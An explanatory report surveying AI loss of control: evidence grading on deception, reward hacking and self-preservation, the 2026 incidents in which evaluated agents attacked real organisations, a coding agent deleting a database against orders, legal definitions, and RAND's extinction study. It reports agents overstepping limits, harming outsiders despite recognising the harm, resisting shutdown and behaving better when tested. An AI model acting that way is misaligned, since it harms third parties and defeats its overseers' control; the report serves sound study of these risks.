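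The environment depends on how important the surrounding systems are, what the AI system can reach, and what its owners authorise it to do. An AI system with access to a cloud provider's computers has more chances to copy itself than a customer-service chatbot, even if the same model runs both. Owners can restrict access, but doing so takes money and time, so a company or state racing against rivals has a reason not to.

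The three conditions are not fully independent. Bengio and colleagues write that one condition is deploying a system where it has "or can gain" the access to cause harm. A system that is good enough at hacking can gain access that nobody gave it, so as capabilities grow, choosing the deployment environment cautiously protects people less.

The report concludes that the AI systems of the time couldn't bring about loss of control. To do so, they would have to combine several abilities over a long period in the real world. Models had shown rudimentary versions of these abilities in laboratories, but they usually failed in basic ways or were detected. They couldn't reliably complete the key steps of copying themselves, and they lost track of their progress on long tasks.

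That judgement rests on evidence published before December 2025. Coding agents could then reliably finish some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The length of task they could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, the judgement could soon be out of date. The account of what loss of control would require should stay valid longer, since it doesn't depend on what any particular model can do.

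### Where military use went

The International AI Safety Report 2026 has no chapter on military use. It sorts risks into three groups: malicious use (AI-generated content and crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons), malfunctions (unreliability and loss of control), and systemic risks (to jobs and to human autonomy). Hackers with links to states appear under cyberattacks, but as malicious users rather than as part of a war. The chapter on loss of control doesn't discuss an army's command network, though one would be a dangerous environment on all of the report's measures.

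The report's statement of its scope doesn't mention armed forces. The nearest thing to a reason is that the report covers only general-purpose AI and only "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of what AI can do. It leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage on the same grounds, though the first edition covered them. That limit would explain leaving out a drone's purpose-built targeting software, but not a general-purpose language model that helps officers plan an attack.

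Two other explanations are plausible, though both are guesses. Military use falls under all three of the report's headings, which correspond roughly to misuse, accidents and structural risk, so it has no obvious place among them. Several of the governments that nominated advisers also use AI in their armed forces, which probably made the subject harder to agree on. Someone who read only the report would not learn that many specialists, including Barnett and Scher, count war among the main dangers of AI.

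The report covers passive loss of control more fully, because its chapter on human autonomy deals with part of it. In one study, clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of working with it. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort, or when they already had a favourable view of AI. Both results fit the story of the air-defence officers who stopped rejecting recommendations. But they concern individuals, and a military command has procedures, training and rivals that might reduce the problem or make it worse.

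### Grading the laboratory evidence

Much of the case for active loss of control comes from experiments like the one with the simulated oversight mechanism, so their quality matters. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, published in October 2026, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute and colleagues graded the evidence that each of 19 studies provides about eight properties that theorists associate with a power-seeking system.

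Three of the researchers rated every study on three kinds of validity. Construct validity is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. For example, a model that produces a falsehood may be deceiving someone or repeating a pattern from its training data. Content validity is whether the test covers the whole property or only part of it. External validity is whether the result would hold outside the laboratory.

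The possible ratings were "reasonable", "proceed with caution" and "insufficient". A study's evidence counted as speculative if any rating was "insufficient". Otherwise it was weak if most ratings were "proceed with caution" and strong if most were "reasonable". Uuk and colleagues then combined the studies of each property into a verdict. Some of the 19 studies bear on several properties, so together they produced 25 results.

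| Property | Meaning | Results for / against | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Planning and acting without help | 3 / 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Making and maintaining copies of itself | 1 / 1 | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralization | Learning the wrong goal, like the coin agent | 1 / 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Changing people's minds | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible |
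| Reward hacking | Scoring well without doing the task | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Using knowledge of itself and its circumstances | 3 / 3 | Weakly implausible |
| Strategic deception | Creating false beliefs to get a result | 6 / 1 | Weakly plausible |

One of the studies of reward hacking shows why the grades are so low. Researchers trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat at. Afterwards, the models rewrote the code that calculated their own reward less than 1% of the time, but nobody had trained them to do this, and further training failed to stop it. The result is striking but artificial, because ordinary training may contain nothing like that series of tasks. A study of self-preservation had a similar weakness. It tested 16 models in invented crises where a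 harmful act was the only way for the model to keep its goal, so a model that chose the harmful act may simply have been solving the problem it was given.

Uuk and colleagues summarise the overall evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible". This grade describes the strength of the evidence, and loss of control could still be likely even if the evidence for it is weak. No one could calculate a probability from the eight verdicts, because there is no tested model of how the properties combine.

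No study earned a "reasonable" rating for external validity, and for the most dangerous properties perhaps none ever will, because responsible researchers can't release a model into the world to find out whether it spreads. Uuk and colleagues conclude that regulators shouldn't demand the same standard of proof for every kind of risk. This is fair, but if the evidence would stay weak even for a real danger, then weak evidence can't help anyone tell whether a danger is real.

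The label also hides large differences. Strategic deception and goal misgeneralization have the same verdict, though the first is based on seven results and the second on only one. The verdict on situational awareness seems to contradict the *International AI Safety Report*, in which Bengio and colleagues write that models "now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests". Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Uuk and colleagues want to know whether a model really has knowledge of itself or has only memorised well-known tests. That is a reasonable scientific question, but a safety tester has a problem either way if the model behaves better whenever it recognises the test. The situational awareness verdict is also the only one that changes direction with the strictness of the raters, from "weakly plausible" under generous scoring to "highly implausible" under strict scoring.

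The Future of Life Institute organised the 2023 petition for a six-month pause, so Uuk had no obvious motive to understate the evidence. The researchers also chose studies partly for their influence, which favours dramatic findings, and still reached a modest conclusion. But they looked only at models released up to mid-2025 and added no later studies, so the assessment covered an earlier generation of AI by the time it appeared.

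### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents in two safety tests acted against real organisations outside the tests. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, reported a security incident mid-month. On 21 July OpenAI said its own unreleased models had caused the incident during an evaluation of their hacking abilities, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses what went wrong, including misalignment in training and evaluation and difficult tasks that left the models without a safe exit.

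A week later, a similar incident occurred at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and whose staff serve in the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report*. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine test. AISI had run the same hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. AISI contained the incident about an hour after discovering it.

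In the most serious case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack people who had nothing to do with the test. AISI (2026) reported in October that no real-world harm resulted. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the test in a simulation to find out why the model had done this. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

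These findings are better evidence of a harmful propensity than the coin agent was. They also weaken a common objection to laboratory evidence, that a model's behaviour in what it takes to be a simulation reveals nothing about how it would treat real people. In the original incident, the model reasoned that the people weren't real when they were. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

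Neither incident was a loss of control as the *International AI Safety Report* defines it, because regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly. AISI regained control in about an hour. By late August OpenAI was publishing a technical report on its models' behaviour and describing new safeguards, which indicates that it had not permanently lost control of them. Both incidents arguably do count under the definition that Uuk and colleagues adopt, in which developers have lost control once they can no longer reliably predict or steer what a system does. Researchers using different definitions could therefore disagree about whether loss of control had already happened.

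Still, the incidents change the picture Bengio and colleagues gave in February, when this sort of behaviour was mostly confined to the laboratory. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reported that AISI described "a shift in the risk landscape" because harm could now come from agents that nobody was deliberately misusing. Many of the same specialists had already changed their tone in the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities published in July. In it, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call behaviour that undermines control a major practical challenge for safety testing and an early warning of loss of control.

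The main source on events outside such tests is the Loss of Control Observatory, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, set up in February 2026 with money from AISI. It collects reports of AI systems lying, ignoring instructions or escaping their users' control. *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that the Observatory recorded 158 incidents in June and 306 in July, and 1,664 in the year to late August. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) presented the July figure as a sharp rise.

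The rise from June to July is less dramatic than it sounds. The total of 1,664 incidents in eight months averages just over 200 a month, so June was unusually quiet, which makes July look worse. The Observatory also depends on people posting about incidents on the social network X, and Eastern Eye reported that most of this year's posts came from software developers who use AI at work. Its staff think the true number is higher, probably rightly, since many users never notice a problem or never post about it. But a monthly increase could also mean that more people used AI agents, or that more of them had heard of the Observatory. Almost none of these incidents can be a loss of control in the report's sense, since a developer who posts about an agent that didn't follow instructions has usually managed to stop it.

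The AI companies reacted to the summer's incidents by locking down their test systems. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that this isn't enough, because the ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept up with what the agents can do. AISI's experience supports this, since its agents were already acting on the live internet when the security team noticed the data leaving.

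### Default extinction or normal technology

Technical experts draw very different conclusions from the same evidence. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are at the pessimistic end. Two of them, Barnett and Scher, think loss of control is the default outcome if superintelligence arrives soon, and that it would probably lead to human extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, to whom Ferguson was replying in 2023, and his colleague Nate Soares defend this position in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

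Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) lay out the reasoning behind such views step by step in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. It is hard to specify exactly what one wants, as King Midas found when his food turned to gold. Like the coffee-fetching machine, a system with the wrong goal would have a reason to resist correction. An AI system that can improve AI might improve itself, and each improvement would make the next one easier, until the system was far more intelligent than its makers. By the time they noticed its goal was wrong, they would no longer be able to defeat it.

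Barnett and Scher consider this outcome the default, not just a possibility, because of how companies build AI. Engineers train a modern system until it behaves well rather than writing its goals into it. Barnett and Scher think the field has little or no understanding of how the resulting system works and no robust way to steer it, so a superintelligence would share human goals only by luck.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject this argument's view of AI. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but took decades to spread and stayed under human control. They distinguish what a system can do from how much power people give it. They argue that a hospital or a power company won't hand important decisions to a system that hasn't proved itself on less important ones, and that a system that took its orders too literally would fail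 long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. They also think people have many ordinary means of control, such as audits, monitoring and limits on access, and that these can improve along with AI.

The other side has a reply to each point. Early tests filter out a stupid machine, but not one that behaves well because it recognises a test, and evidence that models notice tests has grown. Competition may also push companies to hand over power sooner than is prudent. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that experience with weaker systems can't fully prepare anyone for the first one able to take over, because nobody can learn from that failure and try again.

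Defenders of the normal-technology view can answer that this last argument is circular, because it assumes a sudden jump from systems that people can contain to one that they can't. If abilities grow gradually and many companies have similar systems, partial failures should happen along the way, and people can learn from them.

The July incidents were partial failures of this kind, and each side can cite them. In the AISI case, the agents did no lasting damage, and AISI stopped them with ordinary security work. The Singapore Consensus adds that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. This fits the normal-technology view. But Mythos 5 could say that an attack would harm real people and attacked anyway, so it was not the literal-minded machine of the Midas story. Understanding what people want evidently doesn't guarantee acting on it. The incidents seem to show that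 early trials let through more bad behaviour than Narayanan and Kapoor expected, and that human institutions can still cope with it. They can't show whether institutions could cope with a superintelligence, which is the only case the claim about default extinction covers.

The two sides also want opposite policies. Barnett and Scher want governments to build what they call an off switch, the technical and legal means to stop advanced AI development everywhere, and eventually to use it for a halt that might last decades. They rate the risk of losing control as low under this plan, and as high if private companies carried on with little regulation or the US government raced ahead alone. They admit that a halt would delay AI's benefits and would not be a complete strategy, and even then they rate the risk of bad values becoming permanent as medium. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, a society's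 ability to absorb many kinds of failure. They worry that keeping AI in a few hands would concentrate power in a way that makes a single failure catastrophic.

Some critics think the argument that AI poses an existential risk draws attention away from the harm AI already does, such as misinformation and biased decisions, and helps technology companies by making their products seem all-powerful. Swoboda and colleagues find little support for this. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, while talk of extinction was spreading, but the success of ChatGPT explains both. Even if the argument did benefit technology companies, that wouldn't show that the risk was small.

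Bengio's position lies between the two camps, though closer to the worried one. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, trace the danger to agency rather than intelligence. A system that learns by maximising a reward would do best, if it could, by seizing control of the reward and preventing anyone from taking it back. They don't claim that this will happen by default, but they argue that when a harm is extreme and its likelihood unknown, the precautionary principle requires people to assess it carefully before taking the risk.

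Their remedy is a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and estimate probabilities but have no goals of its own. It could help human researchers, and it could check an agent's proposed actions and block the dangerous ones. The proposal would preserve some of the benefits that a halt would delay. The difficulty is as much commercial as technical, because the leading companies are building agents that do the work themselves, and a system that only answers questions leaves that work to people. Someone must also decide how much risk to accept before the system blocks an action, and a general at war may choose a very different threshold from a hospital.

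## Loss of control in law, and an attempt to grade the definitions

Lawmakers also need to define loss of control, because once a law requires companies to prevent or report it, somebody has to be able to tell whether it has happened. The phrase now appears in a European code of practice, a Californian statute, a bill before the US Senate and advice written for governments. The same event can count as a loss of control under one of these texts but not under another.

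An incident from 2025 is a good test case for definitions of loss of control. An AI coding agent, a program that writes and runs software by itself, wiped an entire production database, the live records that a business depends on, after a user had explicitly told it to make no changes. Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, describe the case in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (November 2025). They point out that regaining control of the agent was simple. Recovering the data is a separate problem, and most definitions don't depend on it.

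### One deleted database, five definitions

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) quote its definition of loss of control in full in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. The definition covers the danger of people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists misalignment, deception and self-replication among the possible sources but doesn't require any of them. The user of the coding agent plainly failed to direct it reliably, so on a literal reading the deletion of the database counts as loss of control.

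Stix and colleagues doubt that the drafters meant this. The Code treats loss of control as a "systemic risk", which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. One company's loss of its records hardly meets either condition. They are probably right, though a lawyer has to look elsewhere in the chapter to find this limit. Under the *International AI Safety Report*, the database case clearly doesn't count, because the user had an obvious way to regain control. Rival schools of thought don't explain the difference, since Bengio chaired both the report and one of the working groups behind the Code's safety chapter.

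CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as voluntary. The Act is binding, but a company can show that it complies in some other way. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers to demand information, get access to models and order recalls were due to start on 2 August 2026.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* calls it the first US state law specifically about the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), obliges developers to report several kinds of "critical safety incident", including "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", but doesn't define "loss of control". The deleted database would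 count as this kind of incident only if someone was hurt or killed, for instance because it held a hospital's drug records. Even then, without a definition, the developer could argue that an agent misusing access it already had was never out of control.

Other clauses cover some of what this one misses. Developers must report harm from a "catastrophic risk", which includes a model evading its developer's or user's control and contributing, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion in property damage. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring can also be reportable, even if nobody is hurt, if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

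By 1 January 2027 the state must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of frontier models and their developers, but loss of control is not among the terms it must review. Congress may intervene first. In September 2026 Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), but the talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

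The broadest definition is in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal. It lists seven kinds of behaviour, any one of which counts as a "loss-of-control scenario". They range from subverting a shutdown mechanism to acting against instructions, and only the item on unpredictable behaviour mentions harm to humanity. The definition covers the deleted database and, read literally, would also cover a chatbot that answered in French after its user had asked for English.

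This breadth matters less than it might, because the definition would determine what the Department of Energy measures when it tests how likely a system is to cause such incidents, and wouldn't itself trigger a fine or a shutdown. Developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations would have to take part in the tests or pay at least $1 million a day. It is useful for testers to record small acts of disobedience, which may be early signs of larger ones. But Congress could misjudge the danger if it heard that a model had a 90% chance of a loss-of-control scenario and didn't realise that the scenario might be an answer in the wrong language.

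The bill went to the Senate commerce committee in September 2025. A year later its sponsors were still pressing for a vote, while House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before the November election (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

The remaining two texts aren't laws. In the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues describe advanced AI systems operating "outside of human control, with no clear path to regaining control", whether the loss is passive or active. The 2025 edition, as Stix and colleagues quote it, gave artificial general intelligence as an example of such a system. The new edition drops the example, so the term no longer suggests that the danger can arise only once machines have human-level abilities.

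In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, written for the nonprofit research institution RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) define loss of control as situations where "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The deleted database arguably fits every part of this definition except the potential for catastrophe.

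| Text | Status | How capable must the AI be? | What do people lose? | Must control be hard to regain? | Does the deleted database count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Voluntary, supports a binding law | No level stated | Control | No | Yes, if read literally |
| SB 53 | State law | Trained with over 10^26 operations | Control, undefined | No | Only if it causes death or injury |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Awaiting a vote in September 2026 | Any AI system | Control or oversight | No | Yes |
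| Singapore Consensus | Research priorities | "Advanced" | Control | Yes | No |
| RAND report | Advice to governments | Autonomous and general-purpose | Oversight | No | Probably not |

None of the five definitions requires superintelligence, although Stix and colleagues found that some researchers, including Barnett and Scher, refer to it explicitly when they describe the risk. The threshold of 10^26 operations, which also determines who has duties under the Senate bill, is only a proxy for capability. It measures the computing used in training, so a developer with a more efficient method could build an equally capable model below the threshold.

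People can lose oversight of a system without losing control of it, and vice versa. Air-defence officers who approve every recommendation have stopped overseeing their system, though they could still switch it off. Engineers who watch an agent copy itself and can't stop it have lost control, even though they can see clearly what it is doing.

Each text's purpose helps explain its answer about regaining control. Emergency planners need a term that applies while they can still act, and their plans would start too late if loss of control began only when there was no clear way to regain it. Researchers worried about the worst outcomes can reserve the term for those. Somani and colleagues want governments to agree on one definition, and they are right that nobody has settled when an incident should trigger an emergency response. But a single threshold for testing, reporting and emergencies would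 probably be too high for testers or too low for emergency services.

### Captured weapons and skidding cars

Stix and colleagues also looked for a usable definition in industries that have dealt with dangerous machines for much longer, but didn't find one. In car safety, loss of control can mean that a vehicle rotates away from its driver's intended path. In nuclear regulation, it can mean a runaway chain reaction like the one at Chernobyl, or a mislaid radioactive source. In cybersecurity, it can mean that an outsider has seen personal data.

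Even within defence documents, "loss of control" can refer to information that an enemy has stolen, mishaps in air combat, interference with command and control, or an adversary gaining control of an autonomous or nuclear weapon. The last is nearly the reverse of the usual meaning in AI safety. The *International AI Safety Report* uses the phrase for systems that operate outside anyone's control, whereas a captured missile battery may work perfectly and obey every order the enemy gives it.

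The two meanings call for different safeguards. Access codes and encryption help keep an enemy from taking over a weapon, but they don't stop the weapon's software from picking the wrong target for reasons its builders don't understand. An official who hears "loss of control" and thinks of theft may conclude that the armed forces dealt with the problem decades ago. Both kinds of loss can also happen in one event. Enemy hackers might take over a swarm of AI-guided drones, which would be a loss of control in the defence sense, and then find that the drones did not respond to their commands either, which would be a loss of control in the other sense because nobody could direct the drones.

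The new laws mostly don't regulate armed forces. The AI Act doesn't apply to systems made exclusively for military purposes, and SB 53 excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. SB 53's clause on loss of control causing death has no such exception, so on a literal reading a developer might have to report a death caused by loss of control of its model while the government was using it.

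### Grading disasters by their cost

Since neither AI researchers nor older industries had a common definition, Stix and colleagues looked instead at the disasters people describe. They reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies, most of which never used the phrase "loss of control". They looked for scenarios that explained in some detail how an AI system could cause a bad outcome and that fitted at least one of the definitions in the EU Code, the Senate bill, the *International AI Safety Report* and the Singapore Consensus. They found 40, of which only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate what the outcome would cost.

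They sorted events into three grades. A *deviation* causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. *Bounded* loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. Four of the 12 scenarios were strict and eight were bounded, including two engineered pandemics, two failures of critical infrastructure and a large war.

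In one bounded scenario from Stix and colleagues, an AI system locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow almost to a halt. People take the systems offline and slowly recover, although the AI resists removal. Stix and colleagues also give the example of an AI system that escalates a military conflict until both sides are bombing each other. They expect most such wars would eventually be containable, or at least wouldn't reach the whole world.

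None of the scenarios was a deviation, which Stix and colleagues don't count as loss of control. The deleted database was only a deviation, so it isn't loss of control under their definition, though they allow that such events may be warning signs of worse ones.

To plot the scenarios on a graph, they turned each cost into a score between 0 and 100:

score = 100 × log10(dollars) / log10(5.5 × 10^14)

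The log10 of a number is the power to which ten must be raised to give that number, so log10 of 1,000 is 3. A loss of $1 scores 0, and a loss of $550 trillion, the figure for human extinction, scores 100. The border between deviation and bounded loss of control is $1.4 billion. Log10 of 1.4 billion is about 9.15 and log10 of 550 trillion is about 14.74, so the border scores 100 × 9.15 / 14.74, or about 62.

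Each tenfold increase in cost adds only 6.8 points to the score. This lets one scale cover both a cyberattack and human extinction, but it gives very different disasters similar scores. A loss of $1 trillion scores 81, although extinction would cost 550 times as much by the researchers' own figures.

The border comes from a 2011 risk assessment by the US Department of Homeland Security and other agencies, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. Stix and colleagues adjusted that figure for inflation. But the same assessment set the threshold at $100 million for floods, earthquakes and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. An AI system that wrecked $500 million worth of power stations would be a national-level event by that lower threshold but only a deviation in the Playbook.

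The 12 scenarios don't show where the border belongs either. The least costly one costs $30 billion, which scores 71, so any border below that score would fit them equally well. Stix and colleagues infer from the lack of less costly scenarios that researchers don't use "loss of control" for small events. The lack could also be because people who write disaster scenarios tend to choose large events.

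The most serious weakness is that the second of the graph's two axes adds no information. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which Stix and colleagues compare to stopping a row of dominoes in mid-fall rather than standing the fallen ones up again. Published scenarios rarely include enough detail about persistence to estimate its cost separately, so the researchers used the same cost figure for both axes. Every scenario therefore has two identical scores, and all 12 lie on a diagonal line.

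Severity can easily be high when persistence is low, or the reverse. A trading system might destroy a trillion dollars in ten minutes and stop as soon as somebody unplugged it, while a self-copying program might be impossible to eradicate and do almost no damage. On the graph, the trading system would look far more persistent than the program. Whether people can regain control is also the main point on which the *International AI Safety Report* and the EU Code differ, and a single cost figure can't measure it.

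Stix and colleagues admit that cost may not be the perfect measure and suggest health or wellbeing as alternatives. Either would probably improve the severity score, since a disaster that kills thousands of poor people can cost less than one that bankrupts a few insurers. Persistence would still need a separate measure, perhaps the time needed to stop the system. Stix and colleagues also left out the gradual disempowerment of humanity because it was too uncertain for their method. The two air-defence commands that stopped checking their machines would appear on the graph only once the war had started.

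The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* grades warning signs instead of damage. Its levels run from 0, normal operation, to 5, where the means of control have broken down and corrections no longer work. Isolated incidents in commercial use belong at level 2, which seems about right for the deleted database. But measurable harm is one of the signs of level 4, and the deletion did measurable harm to the database's owner. The scale needs clearer rules for such cases, but it has the advantage that the level can rise before serious harm occurs.

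Campaigners use the phrase much more broadly than the Playbook does. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to the Senate's leaders that AI companies had not been fully transparent about "loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models". That usage fits the Hawley-Blumenthal definition, since the summer's agents went beyond what their operators intended. Under the Playbook's standard the known incidents were deviations, because nobody has shown damage close to $1.4 billion. Stix and colleagues had worried that loose usage would amount to "crying wolf", and a senator who knew only the stricter definitions might think the companies had been unable to regain control of their models.

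The Playbook's practical advice doesn't depend on the graph. Because researchers disagree about which abilities would let an AI system escape control, Stix and colleagues focus on what its owners can limit: where they use it, what it can reach and what it may do. These limits concern the environment, one of the three conditions in the *International AI Safety Report*. For example, a coding agent that only needs to read a database shouldn't have permission to delete it. For high-stakes settings, including the military, they recommend checking how one failure could spread to connected systems and forgoing some uses altogether.

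### What is control?

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) makes the more basic objection that even people who write at length about losing control, including Stix and colleagues, don't first establish what control is.

The complaint is largely fair, but there are exceptions. Barrett and colleagues had already borrowed an account of control from safety engineering, in which a controller keeps a system within set safety limits and loses control when the system leaves them. The glossary of the 2026 Singapore Consensus, published in the same month as Chin and colleagues' paper, defines control as monitoring a system and intervening where needed.

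Both of those definitions are about control of a system, but Chin and colleagues think that people mostly care about getting what they want, and that controlling things is only a means to that. Their example is a farmer who brings in a fine harvest but goes hungry because he can't cook. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The goals can't be things that would happen anyway, so nobody controls the sunrise. Success by luck doesn't count either, so an honest lottery winner had no control over winning.

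Control in this sense requires four things. People must be able to set and change goals, and they need a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting. They also need enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and the people and machines working for them must have goals that fit their own. An army could lose any of these. Its commanders might drift into accepting whatever war aims their software recommends, or its sensors might report targets that aren't there. Cheap drones might arrive faster than its gunners can respond, or a targeting system might go on maximising hits after the government decides it wants a ceasefire.

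Under Chin and colleagues' definition, loss of control doesn't require a superintelligence, and the AI doesn't have to gain the control that people lose. If AI-generated fake evidence swamped the courts, judges would find it harder to reach sound verdicts, even though AI wouldn't be running the courts. Air Canada lost a little control over its prices when its chatbot offered discounts against company policy. Chin and colleagues conclude that the potential for this kind of loss of control has existed for a long time.

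They add that control is always relative to a person or group and to a level. The owner of the deleted database lost control of some records, but not necessarily of the business. This improves on asking whether "humanity" has lost control. If a government's surveillance system works as ordered, the police gain control and the people they watch lose some. The *International AI Safety Report* wouldn't call that a loss of control, because somebody is still in charge of the system. The broad definition also suits passive loss of control, because it focuses on what people can still do for themselves.

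The drawback is that the term no longer identifies a particular kind of danger. Chin and colleagues count autonomous weapons that kill combatants among the ways AI can cause loss of control, because dead people can't set goals. By that reasoning, rifles and pneumonia also cause loss of control when they kill. The concept of levels helps to distinguish grave losses from trivial ones, but not loss of control from harm in general.

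The definition may also miss a case that the narrower ones catch. Suppose nobody could switch off a very powerful AI system, but it happened to do everything people asked. Under the EU Code, people would have lost control of it. Chin and colleagues hold that humanity could keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI, so on their definition people might still be in control. The word "reliably" partly addresses this, because people who couldn't correct the system would have little reason to rely on it. But Chin and colleagues let the people setting the goals decide how much reliability is enough.

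That makes it hard to base a legal duty on their definition. SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. A company can usually find out in that time whether its model has injured somebody, but it can hardly find out whether a society has become worse at setting and achieving its goals.

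## Could AI cause human extinction? RAND's 2025 study

Human extinction is much easier to define than loss of control, because it means that nobody is left alive. Three researchers at RAND, which also published the advice on emergencies by Somani and colleagues, applied this test in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025). Emily Lathrop is an engineer, Alvin Moon is a mathematician, and Michael Vermeer has a doctorate in chemistry, according to Lawfare's profile *Michael Vermeer*.

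The RAND team began with the ways humanity might die out, rather than with AI. Vermeer explains why in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a Scientific American essay about the study published the same month. Forecasters often put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at between 0 and 10%, and the team doubted that such figures help anyone make policy. They asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, leaving aside whether it would try.

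One advantage of this approach is that it doesn't require knowing an AI system's goals, which nobody can yet observe directly, or how intelligent future systems will be. The existing nuclear warheads limit the damage that even a superintelligence could do with them. The approach also answered a complaint from 2023, when hundreds of AI researchers signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority (Vermeer's essay dates the statement to 2024). A critic in Gizmodo, who had met many of the signatories, objected that they gave "no tangible scenario for how such an extreme event might occur". Two years later, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) still found relatively little effort to produce concrete scenarios of a sudden loss of control.

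The RAND team hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They tried to refute this by asking whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, engineered disease or deliberate alteration of the climate, three dangers that people commonly regard as existential.

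RAND's standard for extinction is very demanding. Vermeer estimates that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species, and a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000. To reduce eight billion people to 5,000, an attack could spare only one person in 1.6 million. If the 800,000 never rebuilt a civilization, Ord would call the result an existential catastrophe, but it would not count as extinction under RAND's test.

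### Three routes

The RAND team reached its firmest conclusion on nuclear war, finding "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction" (quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, 2025). Nine countries together have more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. Vermeer writes that even if an AI launched them all, the explosions wouldn't reach everyone because people live too far apart, and some people would most likely survive the fallout and nuclear winter.

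The team couldn't determine whether engineered disease was likely to cause extinction, and couldn't rule it out. The main obstacle to extinction is that some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood what was happening, so the AI would have to reach them after the rest of society had broken down.

The most alarming scenario involved manufactured gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide does. Enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable, whereas ordinary global warming wouldn't kill everyone even if AI accelerated it, since people could move towards the poles. The team calls the gases "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but adds that it is unclear what AI would contribute. People could presumably produce the gases without it.

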